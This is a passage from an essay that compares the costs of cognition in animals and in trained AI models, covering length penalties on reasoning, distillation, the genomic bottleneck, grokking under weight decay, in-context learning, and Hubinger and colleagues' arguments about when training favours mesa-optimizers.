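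A model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in about 43% of groups. GRPO could therefore shorten its reasoning on easy problems even with a token penalty well below 0.00001, where the benefit of the extra accuracy outweighs the penalty. Arora and Zanette tried this kind of rescaling with their own reward, but left it out because both length and accuracy fell sharply. Natural selection doesn't magnify small differences like this, so genetic drift can overwhelm them.

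Arora and Zanette measure an answer's length against the average, which has a similar effect over a long training run. As answers shorten, the average falls, so an answer has to be even shorter to count as short. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that this method eventually cut reasoning too far on easy problems and failed to restrain it on hard ones. One model trained this way for 800 steps produced incoherent reasoning with essential parts missing. Arora and Zanette had stopped training after about 100 steps.

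To predict how a trained system will respond to a penalty on thinking, we therefore need to know how the training algorithm processes the reward, as well as the size of the penalty in it.

### Does the model think less where thinking helps least?

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same penalty per token on every problem, whether or not the answer was right. They sorted the test problems into four levels of difficulty by how often the original model had solved them. Answers became shorter at all four levels. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest problems, fell slightly on the easiest, and rose on many of those the original model had solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

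Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean. If the original model solved a problem unusually often by luck, its success rate on that problem will tend to fall on a second test, and if it solved one unusually rarely by luck, the rate will tend to rise, even if training changed nothing. The results still suggest that a uniform penalty on thinking need not ruin performance on hard problems. The model in the worked example lost 40 percentage points by thinking less about hard problems, but thinking less would barely lower the accuracy of a model that fails those problems with or without long reasoning.

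Before any such training, He and colleagues had found that accuracy varied with length mainly on the partly solvable problems. Accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and was lower for much shorter or longer answers. This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it can't find the answer.

Other developers build the allocation into the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) explains why they might. With a fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer that takes 12,000 tokens earns 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, while an immediate wrong answer earns almost 0. Training would then teach the model to give up on a problem it could solve. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) and *PACE* (2026) avoid this by lowering the penalty on problems the model rarely solves.

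These methods may be useful, but they are a poor test of the evolutionary prediction that a system facing the same penalty for thinking on every problem will think more where thinking brings a larger benefit. If the developers have already lowered the penalty on hard problems, a model that thinks longer about them may only be responding to that change.

A problem's difficulty is also an imperfect guide to how much thinking helps. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote most on problems of intermediate difficulty and less on the hardest ones, and attributed the early stopping to overconfidence. Stopping early on a hopeless problem would make sense if tokens were penalized, but without a penalty, the tokens saved don't affect the reward.

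He and colleagues instead propose adjusting the reward according to the apparent benefit of longer answers. For each problem, their method compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the model's answers with that of the longer half. It then penalizes tokens if the shorter half does better and rewards them if the longer half does. One model with 4 billion parameters used up to 37% fewer tokens on average than before training, and the method's accuracy was up to 4 percentage points above ordinary GRPO on a recent mathematics competition. The comparison directly estimates the benefit side of the inequality, though it can still mislead when confusion makes an answer both long and wrong.

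### When less thinking gives better answers

Extra reasoning can lower accuracy even when training doesn't penalize length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths, keeping the rest of the training the same. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. With a penalty, one model scored 24.7% on AIME using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without one, it used more than 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5%. The pattern was weaker in another model, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

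Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem to explain the decline. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual answers differed from it more often. Suppose a model with short reasoning gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of half the problems and never on the rest. Its average accuracy is 30%. If longer reasoning makes the right answer the most common one on 60% of the problems, but the model gives it only 45% of the time on each of them, average accuracy falls to 27%. A user who took the most common of many long answers would do better, but would have to pay for all of them.

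In cases like these, longer reasoning makes a single answer worse, so the shorter policy is better whatever the penalty on length, even if there is none. It is less clear why training without a penalty didn't produce that policy. Longer reasoning may have been better on the training problems, which differed from those in the tests, or training may have ended with a worse policy than it could have reached.

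Poor training can also exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses by thinking less. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest penalty, cutting answers off at a length limit, and shortened outputs by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to how developers ran the reinforcement learning, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

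He and colleagues found the opposite failure when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters under their uniform penalty for longer. Its answers first became shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. They suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, causing it to produce more invalid or incoherent text. The inequality can't explain why penalizing length would eventually make answers longer, because it compares finished strategies and doesn't account for damage done during training.

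### A simpler method or fewer words?

The evolutionary models predict that a larger penalty on thinking will lead to simpler rules. A shorter answer from an AI model isn't necessarily evidence of a simpler rule. The AI might drop repetition, check its work less, compare fewer approaches, or recall a method that makes the comparison unnecessary. Only recalling a method clearly replaces run-time optimization with something like a rule of thumb.

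In an extreme example of waste from Arora and Zanette, one of the original models wrote more than a page of reasoning when asked for 1 + 1, while the trained version answered in a few tokens. The original model could presumably already answer correctly, so training didn't have to teach it a new rule.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared how often certain words appeared in answers of about 500 and 4,000 tokens. Relative to length, words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in the long answers, while most words associated with exploring alternatives were more frequent in the short ones. Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that the short answers used similar patterns of reasoning in different proportions. *ShorterBetter* (Yi et al., 2025) shortened answers by 50% to 80% without losing accuracy, and the shortened answers contained less repetition, less unnecessary checking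 and less exploration of alternatives. These findings suggest that a model under a length penalty still works through a problem but compares fewer options.

However, the written reasoning may be an incomplete record. A transformer also computes within each forward pass, and a length penalty does not apply to that computation. If a model learns to compare three approaches internally and write down only the best one, its text gets shorter, but the model still optimizes at run time.

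Hubinger and colleagues made a more specific prediction, that pressure for fast running favours precomputed heuristics. They saw run-time optimization as work that training delegates to the trained system, and a penalty on running time discourages that delegation. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain an optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations, whose size is the number of operations and whose depth is the longest chain of them. They called the conjecture speculative, and a length penalty couldn't settle it, because the penalty limits the number of forward passes without minimizing the size or depth of the computation.

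They also expected optimization to be more likely in a system that can save intermediate results and return to them, because it has more time to finish its computation. A language model can do this by writing out its reasoning. A length penalty limits that ability, so by their reasoning it should make optimization less likely.

The experiments support part of the prediction. After Aggarwal and Welleck's training, the model scored up to 10% higher than the original at the same short length, and about 5% higher on average than a related model that had never learned long reasoning, at similar lengths. The training evidently made each token more productive. It may have done so by removing waste, teaching the model better ways to search, or storing useful shortcuts in its parameters, but only the last would confirm the prediction.

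Researchers could separate these explanations by making the model answer without written reasoning before and after training with a length penalty. If the penalty moves work into the parameters, accuracy without written reasoning should rise more than in otherwise identical training without the penalty. The test should also include unfamiliar problems, where stored shortcuts should help less. Aggarwal and Welleck found that their model's accuracy still rose with its token budget on tests of law-school reasoning and graduate-level science, subjects outside its length training. The model therefore hadn't replaced its reasoning with memorized answers to familiar mathematics problems.

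### Distillation as precomputation

Developers can move work from use to training more directly through **distillation**, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher takes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and the student learns to solve it in 500, the slow reasoning happens once, during training, and the student uses 9,500 fewer tokens on each similar problem. Distillation therefore raises the acquisition cost in the cost table to lower the running cost.

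Kimi Team and colleagues used several methods to transfer ability from a long-reasoning model to a short-reasoning one. On AIME, the long-reasoning model scored 77.5% and the short-reasoning model scored 60.8%. Much of the ability transferred, but shorter reasoning couldn't fully replace longer reasoning on problems this hard.

Simple imitation worked less well for Arora and Zanette. They trained the model to copy the shortest correct answer from each group of eight, but it then appeared to do worse than the original model cut off at a fixed length. In an earlier attempt, they had distilled a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters into two much smaller ones. The smaller models wrote long, sophisticated-looking reasoning but did worse on mathematics than comparable models that hadn't learned to reason this way.

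So a student can copy the appearance of reasoning without gaining its benefit. This is also why a distilled model hasn't necessarily stored fast answers. Developers often train students on the teacher's full reasoning, which teaches them to think at length. Distillation becomes precomputation only when the student learns to skip steps that the teacher had to work through.

### Reasoning length and human response times

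If models and people both think longer only when the benefit justifies the extra time or computation, models might write the most on the problems that take people longest. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a model's reasoning predicts human response times. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations between the two for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across the task averages.

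The higher figure is based on only seven data points, and neither figure shows that people and models weigh costs in the same way. A sum with more digits takes both of them more steps, whether or not those steps are costly. Hu and Wang describe critics who argue that different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, and that the text may be long because models have learned to write at length. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim a similarity in how thinking matches the demands of the task, not in the underlying algorithm.

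Hu and Wang tested two open models on six of the tasks at low, medium and high settings of reasoning effort. The correlations between tasks were about 0.89 at every setting. But the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens when the amount of thinking actually changes. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as a limit on length and suggest that the models learn during training how much to write for each kind of problem.

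If that is right, a learned rule of thumb may determine how long the models think, even when the thinking is run-time optimization. A cue that is easy to detect, such as the number of terms in a sum, could trigger longer reasoning without any calculation of its likely benefit. Something similar could be true of animals, since working out whether a calculation is worthwhile would also take time.

Hu and Wang also report earlier evidence that distillation weakens the match with human response times. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students, although the students still wrote long chains of reasoning. Imitation seems to have transferred the style of the reasoning better than the teachers' ability to match the amount of reasoning to the problem.

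### Costs outside the reward

Developers and customers also care about the cost of thinking, and their choices can favour fast models even if no reward depends on length. That cost enters the gradient only if the reward penalises it. Developers decide which models to build and what to train them on, and customers' choices affect which models stay in use.

One such choice is to train a smaller model for longer, which takes more computation during training but less each time the model is used. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on a token takes roughly six. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, performs as well as one with 5 billion parameters trained on 600 billion. The smaller model needs 50% more computation to train but half as much for each token it generates. Its total computation, including training,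 falls below the larger model's once users have generated about 600 billion tokens.

Distillation changes the student's parameters to match the teacher's outputs, and the loss measures only how closely the outputs match. The developer economizes on computation beforehand, by choosing a small student or short answers for it to imitate.

Developers can also use a routing system that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slow one, without changing either model. Like the model in the worked example that could recognize difficulty, the system reserves longer thinking for hard questions, but neither of its models has to learn when to save tokens.

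Effort settings let users partly decide how much a model reasons. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for visible output. OpenAI offers levels of reasoning effort, Google has offered a thinking budget, and Anthropic is replacing fixed token budgets with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models. Changing a setting doesn't alter a model's parameters, but training can teach the model how to respond to it. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose developers added maximum lengths between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens to its training prompts and used Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards to train it to stay within them. In that case, a practical concern about deployment did affect the gradient.

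For a customer, both sides of the inequality are amounts of money. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 2,000 extra tokens cost 2 cents. On the hard problems in the worked example, the extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, so they are worth buying if a correct answer is worth more than 5 cents. On the easy problems, a correct answer would have to be worth more than $1. Customers with different needs can therefore keep both fast and slow models in use, much as different environments favour different kinds of forager.

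Developers may still withdraw a model that costs too much to run. Arora and Zanette note that a company could have to operate at a loss to match a competitor's reasoning model, and *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that such models can use far more energy than others. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, a very large model, from its service for software developers. It said the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.5 did not write out long reasoning before answering, so the withdrawal penalized the model's size more than the length of its thinking.

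## Genomes, weights and the number of different tasks

A model's size affects how much compute it needs to run and limits how much it can store. A genome can store much less, yet it has to specify a brain, while gradient descent can set each of a network's parameters separately. Animals and networks therefore differ more in description cost, the information needed to specify a strategy, than in any other cost of cognition.

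### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of the connections between them would have about 90,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The genome could therefore store this whole table, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain individually. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) assumes that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome contained nothing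 else. Zador calls this mismatch the **genomic bottleneck**.

The exact figure matters little. *Constructive connectomics* points out that such counts overestimate the information a real brain needs, because they treat every conceivable wiring diagram as possible. Genomes can also grow. One lungfish's is more than 40 times as long as ours, so Zador suspects that a short genome may be an advantage and not just a limit evolution couldn't escape. But even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too short to list the connections in a human brain.

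The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that can wire a grid of any size. Zador argues that the bottleneck favours generic rules, both for wiring the brain and for changing it with experience. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local groves are. A rule such as "remember where you found fruit" takes up the same space in the genome whether there are ten groves or a thousand, whereas a list of locations would get longer with each grove.

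### What fits through the bottleneck

Zador also argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so instructions for many ready-made responses must fit through the genomic bottleneck too. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could work in artificial networks. The bottleneck was a small "genomic" network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues briefly trained the larger network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used the small one to rebuild the larger one, and repeated the cycle.

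The larger network for recognizing handwritten digits had about 636,000 parameters, and its genome had about 2,000, or 322 times fewer. Before any further training, the network rebuilt from the genome identified 94% of new digits, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a random one. With 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network still identified 79%. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to its full level even with about 3,500-fold compression.

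The compressed networks were not better learners in general. On a set of colour photographs, they started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training. A network compressed on digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random network.

Compression did help when it removed details specific to the original task. Without compression, a simulated cheetah often learned to travel by tumbling or sliding on its back. Compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%. These experiments used gradient descent at both levels, and what the larger network learned went straight back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals.

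Compressing the learning rules has proved harder. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, gave a network fewer learning rules than connections, expecting it to cope better with changes in its environment. It performed poorly, apparently because it had to discover the rules and assign them to connections at the same time. Parallel research had more success by merging similar rules. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) describes how that method then evolves the merged rules.

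A bottleneck thus favours anything with a short description, which could be a learning rule or a fixed response regular enough to compress.

### Gradient descent without a funnel

Hubinger and colleagues describe the genome as an "information funnel". Selection acts on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, so there is pressure for brain structure to be compressible. They see no such funnel in deep learning, because training selects the parameters directly. A funnel could appear if an automated system had to learn a single policy for designing networks for many different problems. Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, suggests that one could also appear if training were spread across many computers with limited bandwidth between them.

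The space available in an ordinary training run is large. A network with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 160 billion bits, about 27 times as many as the human genome.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) compared training a network's connections directly with training a small second network to generate them. The main network read a stream of ones and zeros and reported whether the last two, three or more digits contained an odd or even number of ones. For each longer stretch of digits, it gained another copy of the same module, which training had to connect to the previous one. With 80 neurons per module, direct training had to set 6,400 new connections each time. With the generating network, the number of trained parameters hardly rose as modules were added.

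In the example networks that Hamidi and colleagues show, direct training produced connections that differed completely from module to module, although every module had a similar job. The generated connections were much alike across modules. Gradient descent trained both kinds of network, so the difference came from the funnel. Without a funnel, nothing in training favored reusing a solution, and each module ended up with a new one.

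### The argument from compression

As in the maze example, a procedure for working out a complicated policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure for short descriptions to favour **mesa-optimizers**, their term for trained systems that themselves perform optimization. Chess has an enormous number of possible positions, but the same strategy of looking ahead with rules of thumb works well in all of them. A network trained on random labels gains nothing from compression, because the labels have no common structure.

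For an animal, the genome supplies the pressure. For a network, the argument needs the premise that training favours short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues name several possible sources of such a bias:

- a limited number of parameters, which pushes the network to get as much performance as it can from the space available
- explicit penalties on the parameters, or constraints on how they connect
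- an implicit tendency of networks to fit simple functions, even without a penalty

These pressures favour different kinds of simplicity, and only some of them concern the length of a description.

### Short, small and simple

The description length of a strategy is the length of the shortest program that produces it, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Parameter norm is instead the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, so it is small when the parameters are close to zero.

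Suppose one network has a million parameters, all equal to 3. A few words are enough to describe it, but its norm is 3,000. Another network has a million parameters, each set at random to 0.001 or −0.001. Its norm is only 1, but describing it takes a million bits. A penalty on description length would favour the first network, while a penalty on norm would favour the second.

Developers commonly penalize the norm of a network's weights, which is called **weight decay**. They can't penalize description length directly, because no program can compute it in general. In the comments on his post, Vendrov says he thinks large networks generalize well because gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, not because it finds short descriptions.

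A commenter replied that training may favour simple behaviours because more parameter settings produce them. For example, if a network is controlled by ten on-off switches and a behaviour depends on only three of them, the other seven can be in any position, so 128 of the 1,024 possible settings produce that behaviour. Only one setting produces a behaviour that depends on all ten. Training that starts from a random setting is then more likely to find the simpler behaviour.

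Vendrov accepted that this could happen under extra assumptions but gave a counterexample. If a network is a single square table of numbers, then for almost every random table, the network's behaviour has no description shorter than the table itself, so the pressure toward short descriptions would be negligible. The strength of the effect in a real network therefore depends on how many of its parameter settings produce similar behaviour.

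Even a strong bias toward simple functions wouldn't determine whether a network searches or uses a stored table, because both can give the same outputs. Training would favor one over the other only if it depended on how the network computes its answers. It might if one method occupied more of the parameter space or used weights with a smaller norm.

### When memorizing becomes expensive

Weight decay provides a clear example of a cost that does enter the loss:

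loss = prediction error + ½*α* × norm²,

where *α* is the strength of the decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this cost to explain **grokking**, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly while failing on new cases and then, after much more training, learns to handle the new cases too.

The main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A network can memorize the answers for the pairs in its training set, or it can learn a general procedure that works for every pair.

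Varma and colleagues call the mechanism behind each solution a circuit, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small parameter norm. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows. A general circuit already handles the new examples, so its norm should stay the same. Above some **critical dataset size**, the general circuit is more efficient.

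For a hypothetical example, suppose that at a given level of confidence, memorizing adds 0.1 to the squared norm for every sum, while the general circuit always has a squared norm of 100. Then the penalties are equal at a dataset size *D* where

½*α* × 0.1*D* = ½*α* × 100,

which gives *D* = 1,000. The strength of the decay cancels out. Both circuits get every training example right, so the benefit side of the inequality is the same for both, and only the sign of the cost difference matters. This is unlike the length penalty on reasoning, where longer reasoning also improved accuracy and the size of the penalty determined whether it was worthwhile.

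Varma and colleagues tested the theory in several ways:

- **Efficiency:** They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on datasets large enough to produce almost purely general circuits. For the same confidence, the norm rose with dataset size in the first group but not in the second.
- **Ungrokking:** They took networks that had learned the general procedure and continued training them on only part of the data. Below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed almost to zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. The results for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicted.
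- **Semi-grokking:** They ran 200 training runs with datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with a clear mixture of the two circuits, and one of these reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

Ungrokking is important because these networks had already learned a general procedure, so training no longer had to find one. The procedure still made no mistakes on the remaining examples, but training replaced it because memorizing so few examples took a smaller weight norm.

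The general procedure in these networks adds numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. It doesn't compare candidate answers, so the experiments are evidence about when training favours general procedures over stored answers, not about when it favours search.

### Later work on grokking

Networks can also grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suspected that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic experiments in which networks reached general solutions without weight decay even though their norms kept increasing. A reduction in norm therefore can't be the only reason networks move from memorizing to a general procedure.

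Stronger weight decay also makes networks grok sooner. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analysed 297 runs in which networks grokked and found that the delay was proportional to the decay strength raised to the power −0.64, so doubling the strength shortens the delay by about 36%. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' prediction, which is about where training ends up, not how long it takes. But if training stops early, a network that would have grokked later looks like one that never would. A threshold measured in a short run could therefore depend on weight decay even if the true critical size doesn't.

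Predicting grokking from the relative speeds of memorizing and generalizing is also difficult. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the point where the two timescales cross to estimate the smallest model that groks. When weight decay varied, only 19 of 42 combinations of settings allowed a comparison, and the crossing point added no significant information beyond the settings themselves.

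Modular addition is also an unusually simple case. Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on there being only two distinct groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A language model needs circuits for many tasks, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Such a model could store some things and compute others, so it might have no single critical dataset size.

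### How many tasks make run-time optimization worthwhile

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for optimization that doesn't depend on short descriptions. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration, so choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total, and the system will face *N* different tasks. The trained system does *x* bits of optimization itself whenever it meets a task, and training has to spend *f*(*x*) bits to give it that ability. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go toward tuning fixed responses. If every task needs a completely separate policy, each task receives only 1/*N* of this tuning. The *x* bits at run time aren't divided, because the system can apply all of them to the current task. The total for each task is therefore

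(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Adding one bit at run time raises the total by 1, but it also lowers the tuning for each task by *f*′(*x*)/*N*, where *f*′(*x*) is the number of training bits needed for the extra ability. The best amount, *x*\*, is where the gain and loss are equal:

*f*′(*x*\*) = *N*.

If *f*(*x*) = *x*², then *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, so *x*\* is half the number of tasks. With *P* = 10,000, the results are:

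| Tasks (*N*) | Best run-time optimization (*x*\*) | Tuning per task | Share of the total done at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

With ten tasks, tuned responses account for nearly all of the performance. With 200, putting the whole training budget into the ability to optimize works best. Hubinger and colleagues give plants as an example of relying on tuned responses. Evolution has to spread its tuning over many situations, so plants' fixed policies stay simple, while animals with nervous systems can work out more complex policies for the situation they are in.

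Their model has no running cost, but it is easy to extend. Let each bit of run-time optimization carry a charge *c*, measured in the same units. The last term becomes *x* − *cx*, and the condition for the best amount becomes

*f*′(*x*\*) = *N*(1 − *c*).

With 100 tasks, raising *c* from 0 to 0.5 lowers *x*\* from 50 to 25, the same value as for 50 tasks with *c* = 0. If *c* is 1 or more, the system should not optimize at run time. More varied tasks raise *x*\* and a higher *c* lowers it, so a prediction based on only one of them can be wrong. A length penalty on reasoning is one source of *c*. Within a single forward pass, *c* would have to come from the other uses of the computation, as in Vendrov's objection.

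The result also depends on *f*. Because *x*² is tiny when *x* is small, the first few bits of optimization need almost no training, and the best strategy in the model includes a little optimization even for ten tasks. Hubinger and colleagues note elsewhere that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. If building any optimization ability takes an extra 1,600 bits, *x*\* is zero below 80 tasks and jumps to about 40 just above 80. A gradual increase in the variety of tasks could then suddenly change the best strategy.

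### What if the tasks overlap?

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every task needs a completely separate policy. Real tasks usually overlap. A chess player who learns that queens are valuable can use that in nearly every game and doesn't have to relearn it for each position.

Suppose that a tenth of all tuning helps with every task and the rest has to be divided among the tasks. With 100 tasks, the best amount of run-time optimization, *x*\*, falls from 50 to about 4.6. Adding more tasks never raises it above 5, because the shared tuning remains useful. If just 1% of tuning is shared, *x*\* is about 25 for 100 tasks. A large number of tasks therefore isn't enough to favour run-time optimization unless the tasks also differ in ways that common rules can't cover.

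Overlap also makes it unclear how to count tasks. Chess could be one task, or each opening or position could be its own task. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the variety at one level while holding the others constant. The model can then predict the direction of the effect, but not how much optimization a particular training set will produce.

Another assumption is that the ability to optimize takes the same amount of training however many tasks there are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm. But a planner also has to know what its actions will do, and that may differ from task to task. If the amount of training, *f*, grew in proportion to the number of tasks, *N*, then *N* would cancel out and a greater variety of tasks would not favour run-time optimization.

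### Transformers trained on few tasks or many

Experimenters can vary the number of tasks directly when they study **in-context learning**, in which a model adapts to examples in its current input without changing its parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task had a hidden rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the model had to predict an output from a few examples of the rule.

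In a simplified version, the rule multiplies the input by a hidden number. Suppose training used only 2 and 5 as the hidden number, and the new examples turn 1 into 3 and 2 into 6. A model that has learned only the training tasks will treat 2 as the more likely number, because it is the closer of the two, and output 6 for an input of 3. A model that has learned a general method will estimate that the number is about 3 and output about 9.

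Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training tasks. Below it, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior includes only those tasks, and it couldn't solve new ones. The transformer came close to ridge regression above the threshold, and ridge regression is optimal for the whole range of tasks from which the training tasks came.

Both kinds of model count as run-time optimizers under the broad definition, because both update on the examples they are given. The first kind resembles the Bayesian winter bird, which knows of two possible conditions and estimates which one it is in. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on enough different tasks stops relying on a stored list of them, not that optimization replaces a rule of thumb.

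The threshold also depends on the model and on how the tasks differ. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that a simple one-layer model needs only a small number of independent tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments that varied the angle over which the tasks were spread. The models switched to a general method at about 120°, or 135° when the training labels contained errors. Many similar tasks may therefore have less effect than fewer tasks that are far apart, as the calculation with overlapping tasks suggests.

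### Accuracy against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why a transformer would learn the general method, since a model that knows the training tasks nearly always predicts the training data better. They studied regression, classification, and a game in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In the urn game, a memorizing model has to store every training urn and work out which one it is probably seeing. The general method is simple, because the model only has to count the colours so far and adjust slightly for small samples.

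They treat training as a contest between the two:

log odds of memorizing = *γT*ᵖ × Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

*T* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much better the memorizing method predicts the training data, and Δ*K* is how much more complex that method is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity by compressing its code and data, then raised each estimate to a power, *β*, before taking the difference. They fitted *γ*, *p* and *β* to the trained models. Since *p* is below 1, evidence for the more accurate method builds up more slowly as training goes on.

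At the start, *T* is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the general method. As training continues, the memorizing method's better predictions count for more and can eventually outweigh its complexity. The model then loses its general ability, even though the data has not changed. More tasks delay this switch, because they make the memorizing method more complex and usually reduce its advantage in accuracy. If *p* were ½, for example, doubling Δ*K* and halving Δ*L* would mean the switch took 16 times as long to occur.

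With only those three fitted numbers, the equation closely predicted the transformers' outputs. In the regression experiments, it explained an average of 97% of the variation over 72 sets of results with different model widths, input lengths and task sizes. It also correctly predicted that the time to the switch rises faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw models trained on a large number of tasks drift slowly toward memorizing, whereas Raventós and colleagues thought further training only brought such models closer to the general method. Some apparent thresholds may therefore partly reflect when training stopped. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation does allow the general method to last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two methods give almost the same answers.

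This order is the reverse of grokking, where networks memorize first and generalize later. In modular addition, both circuits fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay can favour the general one, even though it is slower to learn. In the urn game, the general method is quick to learn but fits the training data less well. Varma and colleagues mention concurrent work that connects the two cases. In-context learning remained strong with weight decay, but without it later gave way to **in-weights learning**, which stores the behaviour in the parameters.

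*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of documents generated from a set of topics. The data needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics, but the data needed to learn the topics individually grows in proportion to that number. With enough topics, the general method therefore appears first and lasts longer before the specialized solution replaces it. Transformers trained on such documents followed the predicted pattern. In these experiments the general method appears first because it takes less data to learn, and the computation needed to run each method plays no part.

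Hubinger and colleagues' model partly reproduces this pattern. With 100 tasks, multiplying the training budget by ten leaves *x*\* at 50 but raises the tuning for each task from 75 to 975. The share of optimization done at run time therefore falls from 40% to about 5%. Longer training favours stored responses if the tasks stay the same. But the model predicts only that the general ability will matter less, while in the transformers the ability itself faded.

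Training can also produce more than two solutions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 different random processes. The models fell into four regimes, memorizing the training processes in two and generalizing in the other two. Both their predictions and their attention patterns supported this division.

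Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a bias toward simplicity in their equation, so their results don't prove that training favours short descriptions. The equation fit well, and fit worse when they removed parts of it, which makes the assumption more plausible for these small problems. They see a crucial limitation in their assumption that the length of a compressed program is linked to how difficult it is to implement in a transformer.

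The bias also depends on the network's width. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers of their transformers, the fitted complexity penalty shrank and the models memorized more. If this holds for larger systems, a bigger network will need more varied tasks, or less training on the same ones, to keep using a general method.

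## Change between lifetimes and within them

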